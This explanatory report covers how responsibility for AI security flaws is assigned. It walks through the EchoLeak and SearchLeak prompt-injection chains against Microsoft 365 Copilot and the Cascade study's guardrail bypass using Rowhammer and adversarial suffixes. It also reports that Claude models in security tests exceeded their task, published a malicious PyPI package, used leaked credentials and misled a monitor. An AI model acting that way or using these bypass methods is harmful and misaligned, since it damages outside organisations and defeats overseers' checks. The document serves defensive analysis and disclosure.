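- Copilot accepted a search query as part of a web address and passed it to the model, which followed any instructions in it. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so tools that block suspicious links let it through.
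- Copilot turned any HTML in the model's answer into harmless plain text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the attacker's image by then. This is a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two events happens first.
- Copilot's CSP allowed images from Bing, and Bing's search-by-image feature would fetch any address given to it. Getting someone else's server to make a request in this way is called server-side request forgery.

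The second and third flaws are kinds of web flaw that security researchers have known about for years. Varonis argues that all three were necessary. Without the injection, the attacker couldn't have put HTML in the answer. Without the race condition, the HTML would have become plain text, and without Bing, the CSP would have blocked the request.

Varonis's published example steals an email's subject line, which can contain a one-time security code. Varonis says an attacker could also have reached files and calendar entries. That is plausible, because Copilot searches with the employee's own permissions, but the example doesn't demonstrate it.

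Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives the whole chain one ID, CVE-2026-42824, and one type of weakness, command injection. It states that Microsoft has fully mitigated the problem and that customers don't need to do anything. This is enough for a customer, but the developer of another assistant would have to read Varonis' report to learn about the race condition and Bing's role. The record doesn't identify which of the three flaws Microsoft repaired. Repairing any one of them would have stopped this attack but left the other two available for a new attack.

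EchoLeak and SearchLeak began differently, but both ended with an approved Microsoft service fetching an address the attacker had chosen. If Microsoft had restricted every such service after EchoLeak, SearchLeak would have failed at its last stage. Varonis now advises companies to check their own lists of approved services for any like these.

Varonis had used the same kind of link before, in an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that it called Reprompt. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Dor Yardeni of Varonis confirmed both attacks were delivered this way. Preventing links from carrying instructions would therefore have stopped both of Varonis' attacks but not EchoLeak, which arrived by email.

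### Why several root causes can be true

One way to test a proposed cause is to ask whether the attack would still have worked if that one thing had been different. EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had not retrieved the email, if the model had ignored it, if the filter had caught the address, or if Teams had refused to fetch it. Since changing any one of these steps would have prevented the theft, it is wrong to call one of them the root cause if that means no other change would have worked.

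Removing a condition that one attack needs may not prevent the harm, because the attacker may have another route. If Copilot's chat window had not loaded images automatically, the same email could still have produced a link for the employee to click. According to Reddy and Gujral, the researchers also explored a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, before they settled on Teams. Aim Labs reported several chains to Microsoft, according to Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025). Blocking Teams alone might therefore have led an attacker to use another service.

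In a comment on Ravia's report, Willison (2025) names three broader conditions for this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Aim Labs warns that any application built on a language model may be vulnerable if it accepts untrusted input. Aim Labs sells a product meant to stop these attacks, so it benefits from a broad warning. Willison's list is more useful to developers because it identifies two conditions besides untrusted input that they can remove. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' emails can't leak private data if it has no access to any.

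A repair is most durable if it covers every attack route and doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's wording. The classifier depends on the wording. Restricting the Teams service works whatever the email says but covers only one service. Blocking every outside address, including those reached through approved services, covers many more routes.

Keeping outside emails out of answers about internal matters would also block undiscovered attack routes through Copilot's email search. But it would remove a useful feature, because an employee might want Copilot to compare a customer's email with an internal price list. Reddy and Gujral suggest mixing outside emails with internal information only when the user explicitly asks. This keeps the feature, but an attacker's email can still do harm whenever an employee makes such a request.

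No model yet reliably ignores instructions from untrusted sources, so the most durable fixes available are in the application, whether or not this failure counts as a flaw in the model.

### How to calculate the effect of a repair

Invented figures show how much difference the choice of repair can make. Suppose an attacker's email gets past the classifier in 50% of attempts. The model follows the instructions in 80% of those cases, and the data gets out in 90% of the cases where it does. The chain succeeds in 36% of attempts:

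0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36

Now suppose the attacker has an independent second route that works 20% of the time. An attacker who tries both fails only if both routes fail, so the chance of success is 48.8%:

1 − (1 − 0.36) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.488

| Repair | Success by the first route | Success by either route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 48.8% |
| Halve the share of emails that the classifier misses | 18% | 34.4% |
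| Remove the first route's outbound channel | 0% | 20% |
| Remove an outbound channel that both routes need | 0% | 0% |

Removing the first route's outbound channel blocks that route completely, but the attacker still succeeds 20% of the time through the other route. That rate may rise, because attackers who have lost their best route will work harder on the remaining one.

Multiplying the attack success rates at each stage gives the correct overall rate only if each rate is measured on attempts that got through the earlier stages. Testers often measure each defence separately. If two filters each miss half of all attacks, multiplying predicts that a quarter will get past both. But if both filters use the same underlying model, they may miss exactly the same attacks, and then half will get past both.

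Routes can also depend on each other. If both need the same model to obey the attacker's instructions, a new version of the model may block both or neither. In the example, the chance that at least one route succeeds ranges from 36%, if the second works only when the first does, to 56%, if the two never work on the same occasion.

The figures above don't support dividing the blame for a chain into percentages, such as 40% for the model and 60% for the application. Removing any one of the three stages reduces the first route's success from 36% to zero, so each stage accounts for all of it, and the shares add up to 300%.

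The amount of risk each defence prevents depends on the order in which the defences are added, so measuring it doesn't solve the attribution problem. The classifier lowers the attacker's success rate from 100% to 50% if it is added first, a reduction of 50 percentage points. If it is added after the other two defences, it lowers the rate from 72% to 36%, a reduction of 36 points.

If investigators split blame equally among the stages of an attack, each stage's share depends on how many stages they count. With three stages, the model gets a third. If they count the outbound channel as three stages (output filter, image loading and approved services) instead of one, the model's share falls to a fifth for the same attack. Two companies may still agree on percentages in a contract, but those percentages are a rule for sharing costs, not a measure of what caused the attack.

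### Combining model, software and hardware flaws

EchoLeak and SearchLeak combined flaws in a model and an application. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) studied chains that also include libraries and hardware in *Cascade*. They collected 100 papers on attacks against models and 100 CVE records for AI frameworks and libraries, along with hardware attacks such as changing bits in memory. They sorted the attacks by the harm they do and the access they require.

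The Cascade system takes a description of a product, an attacker's goal and the attacker's level of access. A language model then selects attacks from the collection, tests them and combines them into sequences. It replaces the steps that fail and continues until a sequence works or time runs out.

One combined attack uses CVE-2024-8309, a flaw in the LangChain library that lets a user's prompt alter a database. Attackers who want an assistant to repeat false information normally need access to its database or to a public source that it reads. The LangChain flaw gives database access to anyone who can send a prompt, so a flaw in a library can make an attack on the model practical for more people.

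The main demonstration is against a product with three protections. A query enhancer rewrites each prompt, which tends to spoil carefully worded attacks. A guardrail, which is a separate model, blocks unsafe prompts, and the model that writes the answer has its own safety training. The attack deals with each in turn:

1. The attacker crashes the query enhancer through a code-injection flaw in a library. The product treats the enhancer as optional, so prompts now pass through unchanged.
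2. The attacker changes a bit in the guardrail's memory with Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones. The guardrail misreads the prompt and approves it. The answering model has its own copy, which is unaffected.
3. The prompt ends with a string of apparent nonsense, calculated to make the answering model comply. This worked for 82% of the test prompts.

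Banerjee and colleagues tried three ways of changing the guardrail's memory. Two alter attention values, which control how much weight the guardrail gives to each part of the prompt.

| What the changed bit affects | Prompts that get past the guardrail | Calculated success of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| A word that would trigger the guardrail | 82% | 65% |
| The attention given to that word | 72% | 57% |
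| The attention given to a random part of the prompt | 94% | 75% |

The random change works best because most words in a harmful prompt are harmless. If one of these gets a very large attention value, the guardrail gives little weight to the rest. The random change is also easier to make, since the attacker doesn't have to find a particular word in memory.

The 75% comes from multiplying 0.973, 0.94 and 0.82. Banerjee and colleagues took the first number, the chance of changing the bit, from earlier Rowhammer research. They cite a software tool for their own fault injection, so they probably simulated the changes rather than attacking memory chips. They also left out the chance of crashing the query enhancer. If the crash succeeded half the time, the total would fall to about 38%.

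The attacker must also run programs on the same physical machine as the guardrail. Calculating the nonsense text for each prompt took about two hours on average, using four GPUs. The study is good evidence that such flaws can be combined, but 75% isn't an estimate of how often the attack would work against a real product.

Patching the library flaw wouldn't protect the query enhancer for long, because the study lists flaws in several other programs, including TensorFlow and Kubernetes, that could crash it instead. Refusing all prompts while the enhancer is down would be a more durable fix. The attacker could still take the product out of service but couldn't use the crash to get a harmful prompt through.

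### Anthropic's test incidents

Causes in several layers can also combine without an outside attacker. In four incidents during security tests in 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The model's task in each test was to find a piece of data hidden in a fictional company's network. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a setup mistake in the test environment, built by the security company Irregular, left the internet open.

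In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's database.

Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, traces all four incidents to one root cause, the misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July before the company found the fourth, similarly describes the first three as closer to an operational failure than a model failure.

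In September Anthropic revised that judgement. It now calls the configuration error the "proximate cause" and the models' conduct a second failure, though it still believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented the incidents. But the models carried out attacks that the open connection only made possible.

Anthropic tested how the models contributed to this by rerunning them from points in the original records with one detail changed. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 much more likely to acknowledge that possibility (the rate rose from about 11% to 88% at one point), but its actions barely changed. When a message stated outright that the server was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

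Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder to stay within the task's limits came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Changing what the model read changed its behaviour while the network stayed open, so the model's conduct was a separate cause.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute supports the same conclusion. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. Fixing Anthropic's test environment would not have prevented those actions.

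The models also failed in different ways under the same misconfiguration. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

Investigators can trace earlier causes. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic had left certain exercises out of Mythos 5's training, including some that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The security company's scanner also contributed by leaking the credentials the model used to enter the database.

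A model's own judgement and the monitor that checks it are not always independent defences. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to the same mistaken conclusion that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

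Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check that the environment is sealed before each test and to monitor models while they work. It also wants prompts to tell a model not to use the internet, rather than say it has no access. If someone has misconfigured the network, saying the model has no access would be false and may mislead it, while the instruction would still apply.

Better training has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only after correctly concluding that the environment was simulated.

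Isolation is the more durable fix for a test that doesn't need the internet, because it works even if the model behaves badly. Many commercial agents need internet access to do their work, so their makers have to rely more on the model's behavior and on limiting its permissions.

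## Who has to fix, report and answer for a flaw

When an attack passes through parts from several suppliers, usually more than one supplier could have stopped it, and each can blame the others. It is easier to decide who must act if we separate four duties: repairing the defect, protecting users until the repair arrives, telling others about the defect, and bearing legal liability, such as a fine or compensation. These duties often fall on different parties, as two of the earlier examples show.

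| Duty | Flaw in PyTorch's file loader | Stranger's email misleads an assistant that calls a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | PyTorch's developers correct the code, and whoever runs it installs the new version | The model's supplier can make the model harder to mislead, but can't rule it out |
| Protect users meanwhile | The product's maker stops opening strangers' files | The company running the assistant stops it from sending mail |
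| Tell others | PyTorch's developers publish the flaw, and each maker tells its customers | The company tells the model's supplier and anyone whose data leaked |
| Bear liability | Law and contracts decide, and may pick the product's maker | Law and contracts decide, and may pick the company |

The company that can protect users soonest often can't fix the flaw itself. When the flaw is in a library, a product's maker can switch off file uploads within an hour, but a corrected version of the library may take weeks.

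### Shared responsibility models

Cloud providers publish shared responsibility models, which divide security tasks between provider and customer according to what the customer rents. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer runs its own model on rented machines. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider runs the model and the customer writes an application that calls it. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished product, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

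Microsoft generally gives each security task to whoever performs the work, and sorts the work into three layers. The platform layer includes protecting the machines, training data and weights, and filtering harmful inputs and outputs. The application layer includes inspecting the material that goes into a prompt and the model's interactions with plugins and data sources. The usage layer includes controlling accounts and devices and teaching staff to recognise AI-generated fakes.

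A company that hosts its own model has work in all three layers. If it calls a hosted model instead, the provider takes over most of the platform layer, and if it buys a finished assistant, the provider takes over most of the application layer too. Microsoft advises companies to start with finished products because these leave them the least to do. The advice is reasonable for a company with few security staff, though Microsoft also sells such products.

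Google Cloud's *Vertex AI shared responsibility* divides security duties between Google and the customers who use its platform for building and running models. Google protects its data centres, networks and platform. Customers control access to their data, secure and test their own applications, and watch them for incidents. Google also supplies ready-made containers and virtual machine images and publishes new versions when someone finds a vulnerability in them, but customers must make sure they are using the latest version. Even a simple repair, such as fixing a flaw in PyTorch, could therefore need work from three parties: PyTorch's developers correct the library, Google rebuilds the container, and the customer switches to it.

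The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a third version, by Manral (2023), in *Generative AI*. It pays more attention to prompts than Google's list does:

| Task | Own model on rented machines (IaaS) | Hosted model (PaaS) | Finished software (SaaS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the model | AI service user | AI service provider | AI service provider |
| Filtering prompts | AI service user | Both | Mostly the AI service user |
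| Securing the application | AI service user | AI service user | AI service user |

The last column is hard to apply. Manral defines the AI service user as a business that builds applications on a provider's AI. For finished software, that could mean the firm that made the product or the firm that bought it. The buyer usually can't see the prompts that the product sends to its model, so it couldn't filter them. Microsoft is clearer here because it describes safety systems built into both its hosted models and its finished products.

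### Where prompt injection falls

Suppose the office assistant, which calls a hosted model, sends out a confidential document because of instructions in a stranger's email. Under Microsoft's scheme, both the platform's filter and the application's own inspection should have caught the hostile text. Neither party promised to catch everything, and each can say the other was responsible for catching whatever got past its own checks. Manral's scheme has the same problem, because the provider supplies "some" control over prompts and the service user handles the rest, with no defined boundary between their responsibilities.

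Google's list doesn't mention prompt injection. The nearest item is the customer's duty to secure its own applications, so the problem falls to the customer by default. That is workable for permissions, which the customer controls, but poor for the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email, which the customer can't change.

*Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, a proposal to the Coalition for Secure AI, notes that Microsoft's scheme predates agents. The proposal would divide duties among customers, the service providers that deploy a system, and model providers. Model providers would test the model with simulated attacks and disclose what they know about it, while service providers would test the complete agent. The proposal would also make someone responsible for how much freedom an agent has. This addition is the most useful for the office assistant, because permission to send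 mail let a misleading email cause a leak. The proposal warns that people may dispute who owns which duty, and gives this as "the exact reason" for defining the duties.

Two companies can avoid much of the argument by assigning each one actions it can take, rather than types of attack to handle. An agreement that "the provider handles prompt injection" specifies almost nothing that either company must do. They could instead agree that the provider will update its filter within two days of a report, and that the customer will be able to stop the assistant's outgoing mail at any hour.

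### What AI vendors' disclosure policies cover

A researcher who finds a flaw needs to know which company will accept the report. Many companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how to report a flaw and often promises not to sue people who follow the rules. A bug bounty programme also pays for valid reports.

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies from lists of AI products in nine categories kept by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's vulnerability disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines, and found 168 policies. To check their classification, two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages about AI and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.816).

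They found no way to report a vulnerability at 96 companies, or 36%. About 40% paid for reports, and 16% had a policy for accepting them but didn't pay. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI security. Among companies that make models, 48% mentioned it and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of platforms for data science and machine learning.

Policies that did mention AI varied by type of flaw:

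| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection comes from only 14 policies. The ten companies that accept it are about 4% of the sample. The other companies don't necessarily refuse such reports. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI vulnerabilities, yet the company's developers had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code. Piao and colleagues count 115 companies whose policies, like Cursor's, don't mention AI vulnerabilities, so a researcher can only send them a report and see what happens.

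Companies accept reports of a flaw more readily when their policies describe the flaw by its result. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised data access accepted reports of it, even though prompt injection can cause it. A researcher who has used a hidden instruction to read another customer's files should therefore begin the report with the file access. The study's Gartner sample leaves out many small firms that add a bought-in chatbot to an existing product, and preliminary analysis suggests that these firms' policies mention AI even less.

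### Four companies' bounty terms

As of August 2025, the large model companies differed on which flaws their security programmes covered. Google excluded jailbreaks from its security rewards because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and might be impossible to prevent completely. It sent reports of abuse to a separate programme. Google and Microsoft had both accepted reports of model extraction since 2023, and Google explained that a model's architecture and weights can be sensitive intellectual property.

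OpenAI took the narrowest position on model behaviour, holding that model safety issues are a poor fit for a bug bounty because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Anthropic sought reports on the safety of its Claude models and had expanded its bounty, hoping to improve their safeguards. Microsoft used its AI bug bar to rate prompt injections by what an attacker could achieve, and later refused the Copilot findings on similar grounds.

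Terms for third-party tools were less developed. Of the nine companies in the study that actively encouraged AI reports, only three listed plugins or programming interfaces among the things to test. Anthropic responded to the MCP findings by saying that developers must sanitise their own input, which also left much of the work to the makers of tools and applications. A researcher who finds that a third-party tool can mislead a model may have to report it to the tool's maker, the application's developer and the model's supplier, and may find that none has a programme covering it.

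All these terms can change quickly. Piao and colleagues counted 205 changes to the AI parts of 46 companies' policies between 2018 and August 2025, and Microsoft made the most. A researcher should read the current version before testing, because the legal protection usually covers only what the policy allows.

### Complaints about passing reports along

Researchers complain that companies use narrow scopes to pass reports to someone else. A 2026 opinion article in Security Boulevard describes flaws that one security company found in several AI tools over six to eight months. Outsiders could use the flaws to steal data, take over AI browsers or plant false entries in an assistant's memory. AI vendors "almost universally" replied that these were not their problem. They accepted responsibility for the model but treated prompt injection, website flaws and browser security as outside their programmes.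 The article doesn't name the vendors or reproduce their replies, so readers can't judge whether the refusals were fair. But its account is consistent with the measured policies, some of which exclude whole types of attack.

Vendors that gave reasons in their policies for narrow scopes most often cited a lack of demonstrated security impact (eight cases) or said that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Others said that researchers couldn't reproduce the problem reliably, that the risk was low, or that no patch was possible.

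The first reason is the strongest. A company that pays for reports of every rude or false answer will receive thousands of them and may overlook the one about a flaw that exposes customers' data. The argument about patches is weaker, because repair is only one of the four duties. A supplier that can't retrain its model this month can still warn the companies that use it, and those companies can withdraw a permission the same day.

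Flaws in models can be difficult to reproduce. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, explain that a report of a spam filter missing one message is nearly useless, since everyone expects some errors, but a report with a simple method for getting any message through is valuable. They also warn that a vendor could reject a valid report by claiming that the model is within its normal error rate, which outsiders would be unable to check. If the supplier of a hosted model changes it without notice, the researcher can no longer reproduce the attack.

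Cattell and Ghosh propose that vendors state in a model card what the model is meant to do, and that an adjudication process decide whether a reported flaw is valid. This would help most when the vendor and the person reporting the flaw disagree about statistics, but someone would still have to pay the adjudicators and persuade vendors to accept their decisions.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

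In Europe, suppliers have less freedom to decide. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, and it places its main duties on the manufacturer. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a company counts as the manufacturer if it sells a product under its own name, even if another company built it, or if it assembles bought-in components into a new product. A firm that puts its brand on another company's assistant may therefore have all the manufacturer's duties without having written any of the code.

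The duties start in two stages:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The other main duties, including care in choosing components, handling vulnerabilities and notifying upstream suppliers |

The European Commission published non-binding guidance on both stages on 27 July 2026, according to its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The EU's Official Journal published it on 17 November, according to InfoEUROPA's *Orientaciones sobre la aplicación del Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia* (2026).

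From December 2027, the European Union (2024) law, as adopted, will require manufacturers to exercise due diligence so that third-party components, including open-source ones that nobody supplies commercially, don't compromise their products. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component will have to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component and also deal with it in its own product.

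According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary, the guidance makes some exceptions to upstream notification. A manufacturer needn't notify a maintainer if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows about the flaw, so thousands of companies won't have to email PyTorch's developers about a published one. It also needn't notify anyone upstream if the component has no maintainer, or if it no longer relies on the original maintainer for new versions and fixes. If the maintainer has its own reporting channel, the manufacturer should use it, particularly when early publicity would help attackers.

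### Reporting exploited vulnerabilities

The reporting duty already applies, including to products sold before the Act and products their makers no longer support. It covers a vulnerability, however serious, only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. A research demonstration like EchoLeak, which no criminal is known to have used, wouldn't trigger it.

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting sets out the deadlines, which run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. Under the guidance, that is when a first assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. Suppose the maker of a desktop assistant reaches that point at 9 a.m. on a Monday:

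1. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday, it sends an early warning. This needn't contain a full analysis, only that the maker is dealing with a reportable event and which EU countries the product is sold in.
2. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, it sends a fuller notification that describes the problem and what it has done or plans to do.
3. It sends a final report no later than 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. For a severe incident, the final report is instead due a month after the second notification.

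The maker submits each report once, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform sends it to ENISA and to a national incident response team. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was running by 14 September. The maker must also inform affected users but doesn't have to publish details that would help attackers.

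ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) extends the reporting duty to open-source software stewards (organisations that support open-source projects), to the extent that they are involved in a product's development. A foundation that helps develop an AI library may therefore have to report, even if it sells nothing.

The duty to report severe incidents could cover prompt injection, even though a maker might argue that a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions isn't a vulnerability in its product. An incident is reportable if it harms the product's ability to protect the confidentiality or integrity of data, and an email that makes an assistant leak files seems to do that. The maker would then have to report the theft even if no one had settled whether the model was defective.

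### Which AI products the Act reaches

The Act applies to software that users install and run on their own devices, but generally not to software they reach only through a web browser. This produces some odd results for the three products that contained, or might have depended on, the flawed version of PyTorch.

The accuracy website faces the greatest danger because it opens strangers' model files. But customers use it through a browser, so the Act probably doesn't cover it, even if attackers exploit the flaw there. The Act does cover the photograph program, because people install it, though the program never runs the flawed code. Its maker doesn't have to report attacks on other products, since makers must report a flaw in a component only if attackers have exploited it in their own product. From December 2027, the maker will still have to handle the flaw, perhaps by updating PyTorch.

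The Act doesn't cover the customer-service chatbot as a web page. If its maker also releases it as a phone app, the Act covers the app and any remote software that the maker designed and the app needs for one of its functions. The hosted model probably isn't part of the product under this rule, because another company designed it. The maker would have to assess the risk of relying on the model, much as it would for a component bought from a supplier.

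Products outside the Cyber Resilience Act can still come under other laws. If the website or the chatbot leaks personal data, the company responsible for the data must notify a supervisory authority within 72 hours under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Banks and other financial firms have a separate deadline, which can be as short as four hours after they classify an incident as major. One attack on an installed assistant could therefore require its maker to report under the Act and a customer to report under the GDPR, while only the model's host can fix the flaw.

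### Answering for a defect someone else must repair

Suppose the desktop assistant contains an open-source inference library, and criminals are using a flaw in it to read users' documents. The library's two volunteer maintainers expect a fix to take six weeks. The assistant's maker didn't write the faulty code and has nobody who understands it.

The maker must still send its early warning within 24 hours and tell affected users. It can protect them by switching off the feature that uses the library. Because this is a mitigating measure, it probably starts the 14-day period for the final report, well before the volunteer maintainers have finished a fix. From December 2027 the maker will also have to remediate the flaw in its product, even though the code belongs to someone else. If the maintainers give up, it can replace the library, pay someone to write a patch or remove the feature for good.

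A manufacturer that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the limit is €25 million. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which may cost more than the fine. The European Union included a rule that reporting alone does not increase a manufacturer's liability, so that fear doesn't discourage reports, but the manufacturer can still be liable for the flaw.

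This arrangement is hard on small makers, but customers and regulators can identify the company whose name is on the product, while they may never find the author of one function in a library. The maker can also choose its components, limit what they can do and drop those that nobody maintains.

### The AI Act's rules for the value chain

The EU's AI Act, also adopted in 2024, assigns duties to companies along the supply chain, mainly for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. Another company becomes the provider if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

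If a recruitment firm buys a general-purpose chatbot and turns it into a tool that scores CVs, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although it can't retrain the model inside. The chatbot's original supplier must cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Providers of high-risk systems must also have written agreements with their component suppliers covering the information and technical access the providers need. Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are publishing general-purpose models.

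Since August 2025, companies that supply general-purpose models have separately had to give documentation to businesses that build on those models, with an exception for some open-source models. Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems were to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. A supplier can find the date that applies to its system in the current consolidated text.

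In the recruitment example, the AI Act helps the firm get information about the model before anything goes wrong. If the firm sells the tool as an installed program, the Cyber Resilience Act also requires the firm to report when attackers exploit a flaw in the tool.

### Supplier contracts and US practice

A contract can settle who pays for a repair and how soon a supplier must share what it knows, but it can't transfer a manufacturer's legal duty to report. Addleshaw Goddard advises manufacturers to require notice from their suppliers early enough to meet the Act's deadlines, and to expect business customers to ask the same of them.

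A clause that only requires notice may not be much use, because if a model's host reports just "a security incident", the product's maker can't tell whether its own users are affected. A better clause would require the host to say which models and dates are involved, whether outsiders read any prompts, and what customers can do until the repair is finished. It could also require the host to give warning before replacing a model, so that the maker can repeat its tests. A small company may have little power to negotiate such terms with a large host, but it can compare hosts' standard terms before choosing one, or send the host less data. A free open-source library usually has no supplier to negotiate with, so the maker may have to pay for support or do the work itself.

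The US duties that Cattell and Ghosh described in early 2024 depended more on the sector and the customer. Civilian federal agencies and many of their technology contractors had to have vulnerability disclosure policies, and the Food and Drug Administration required disclosure programmes from makers of medical devices. A company selling a chatbot to the public had more freedom to decide which reports to accept.

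US researchers also worried that a company might accuse them of breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. They had long campaigned for legal protection for good-faith research. A company can offer some protection through a safe harbour clause, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. In the 2025 study, which was not limited to US companies, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had such a clause, compared with 18% of the others. If a policy has no such clause, a researcher who tests the product without permission takes a legal risk and may decide not to report a flaw.

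## How to assess a whole product

A company that has to answer for flaws in other suppliers' components needs to find them before attackers do. It can assess its product in seven steps:

1. List every component, including those it rents or calls over a network.
2. Draw how data moves between the components and mark the security boundaries it crosses.
3. Collect each supplier's evidence about its component, with the assumptions behind it.
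4. Test each component.
5. Test the assembled product.
6. Record each finding, with the organisation that has agreed to repair it.
7. Repeat the affected steps when a part changes.

The company needn't perfect one step before starting the next. Tests often turn up a component that nobody had listed.

### Listing the components

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe models and datasets as well as software.

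CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* describes a fictional text-to-speech model as an example. The model's entry lists its publisher, its version and the older model it is based on, and points to a separate entry for the training data. A model card inside the entry records the task, architecture, error rate, known limitations and ethical risks. The record of earlier models is probably the most useful part for security, because it can show whether a fine-tuned model is based on one with a known backdoor. The weakest part of the example is the dataset's version, which is just "SNAPSHOT" and doesn't show which data the developers used.

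SPDX has one profile for models and another for datasets. The dataset profile covers where the data came from, how it was collected and processed, and what its licence allows. According to nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a model's entry must include a supplier, download location, version, purpose and release time. Performance measures, degree of autonomy and safety risk are optional, so a valid entry can identify a model without describing how it behaves.

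In May 2026 the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies agreed on minimum contents for AI bills of materials, according to ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Watch's *G7 working group advances cybersecurity approach for AI systems* reports that these include data flows and the processing that passes between internal and external services, which a plain parts list would leave out. The guidance is voluntary.

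Existing documentation is far from complete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports scores for bills of materials generated for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The OWASP tool used to generate them reads a model's public page and files, fills in a CycloneDX document and scores it out of 100. The mean score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7.

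| Information | Share of models that had it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and package URL | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to a version-control repository | 59% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Even a score of 54 overstates how complete the documents are, because 20 of the 100 points are for basic fields that every document had. Nearly all the documents also had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The zero for intended use is probably due more to the tool than to the publishers, since model cards commonly state it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. A company that generates its inventory this way will learn which model it has, but usually not which data went into it.

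CycloneDX can list configurations, and the version 1.7 standard from Ecma International also covers services, so a company could record its system prompt and the hosted model it calls. But an entry contains only what the company knew when it wrote it. If the host replaces a model without renaming it, the entry stays the same while the product's behaviour changes. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models through a cloud service. Eight of the model identifiers had no date, so the same name could later refer to an updated model.

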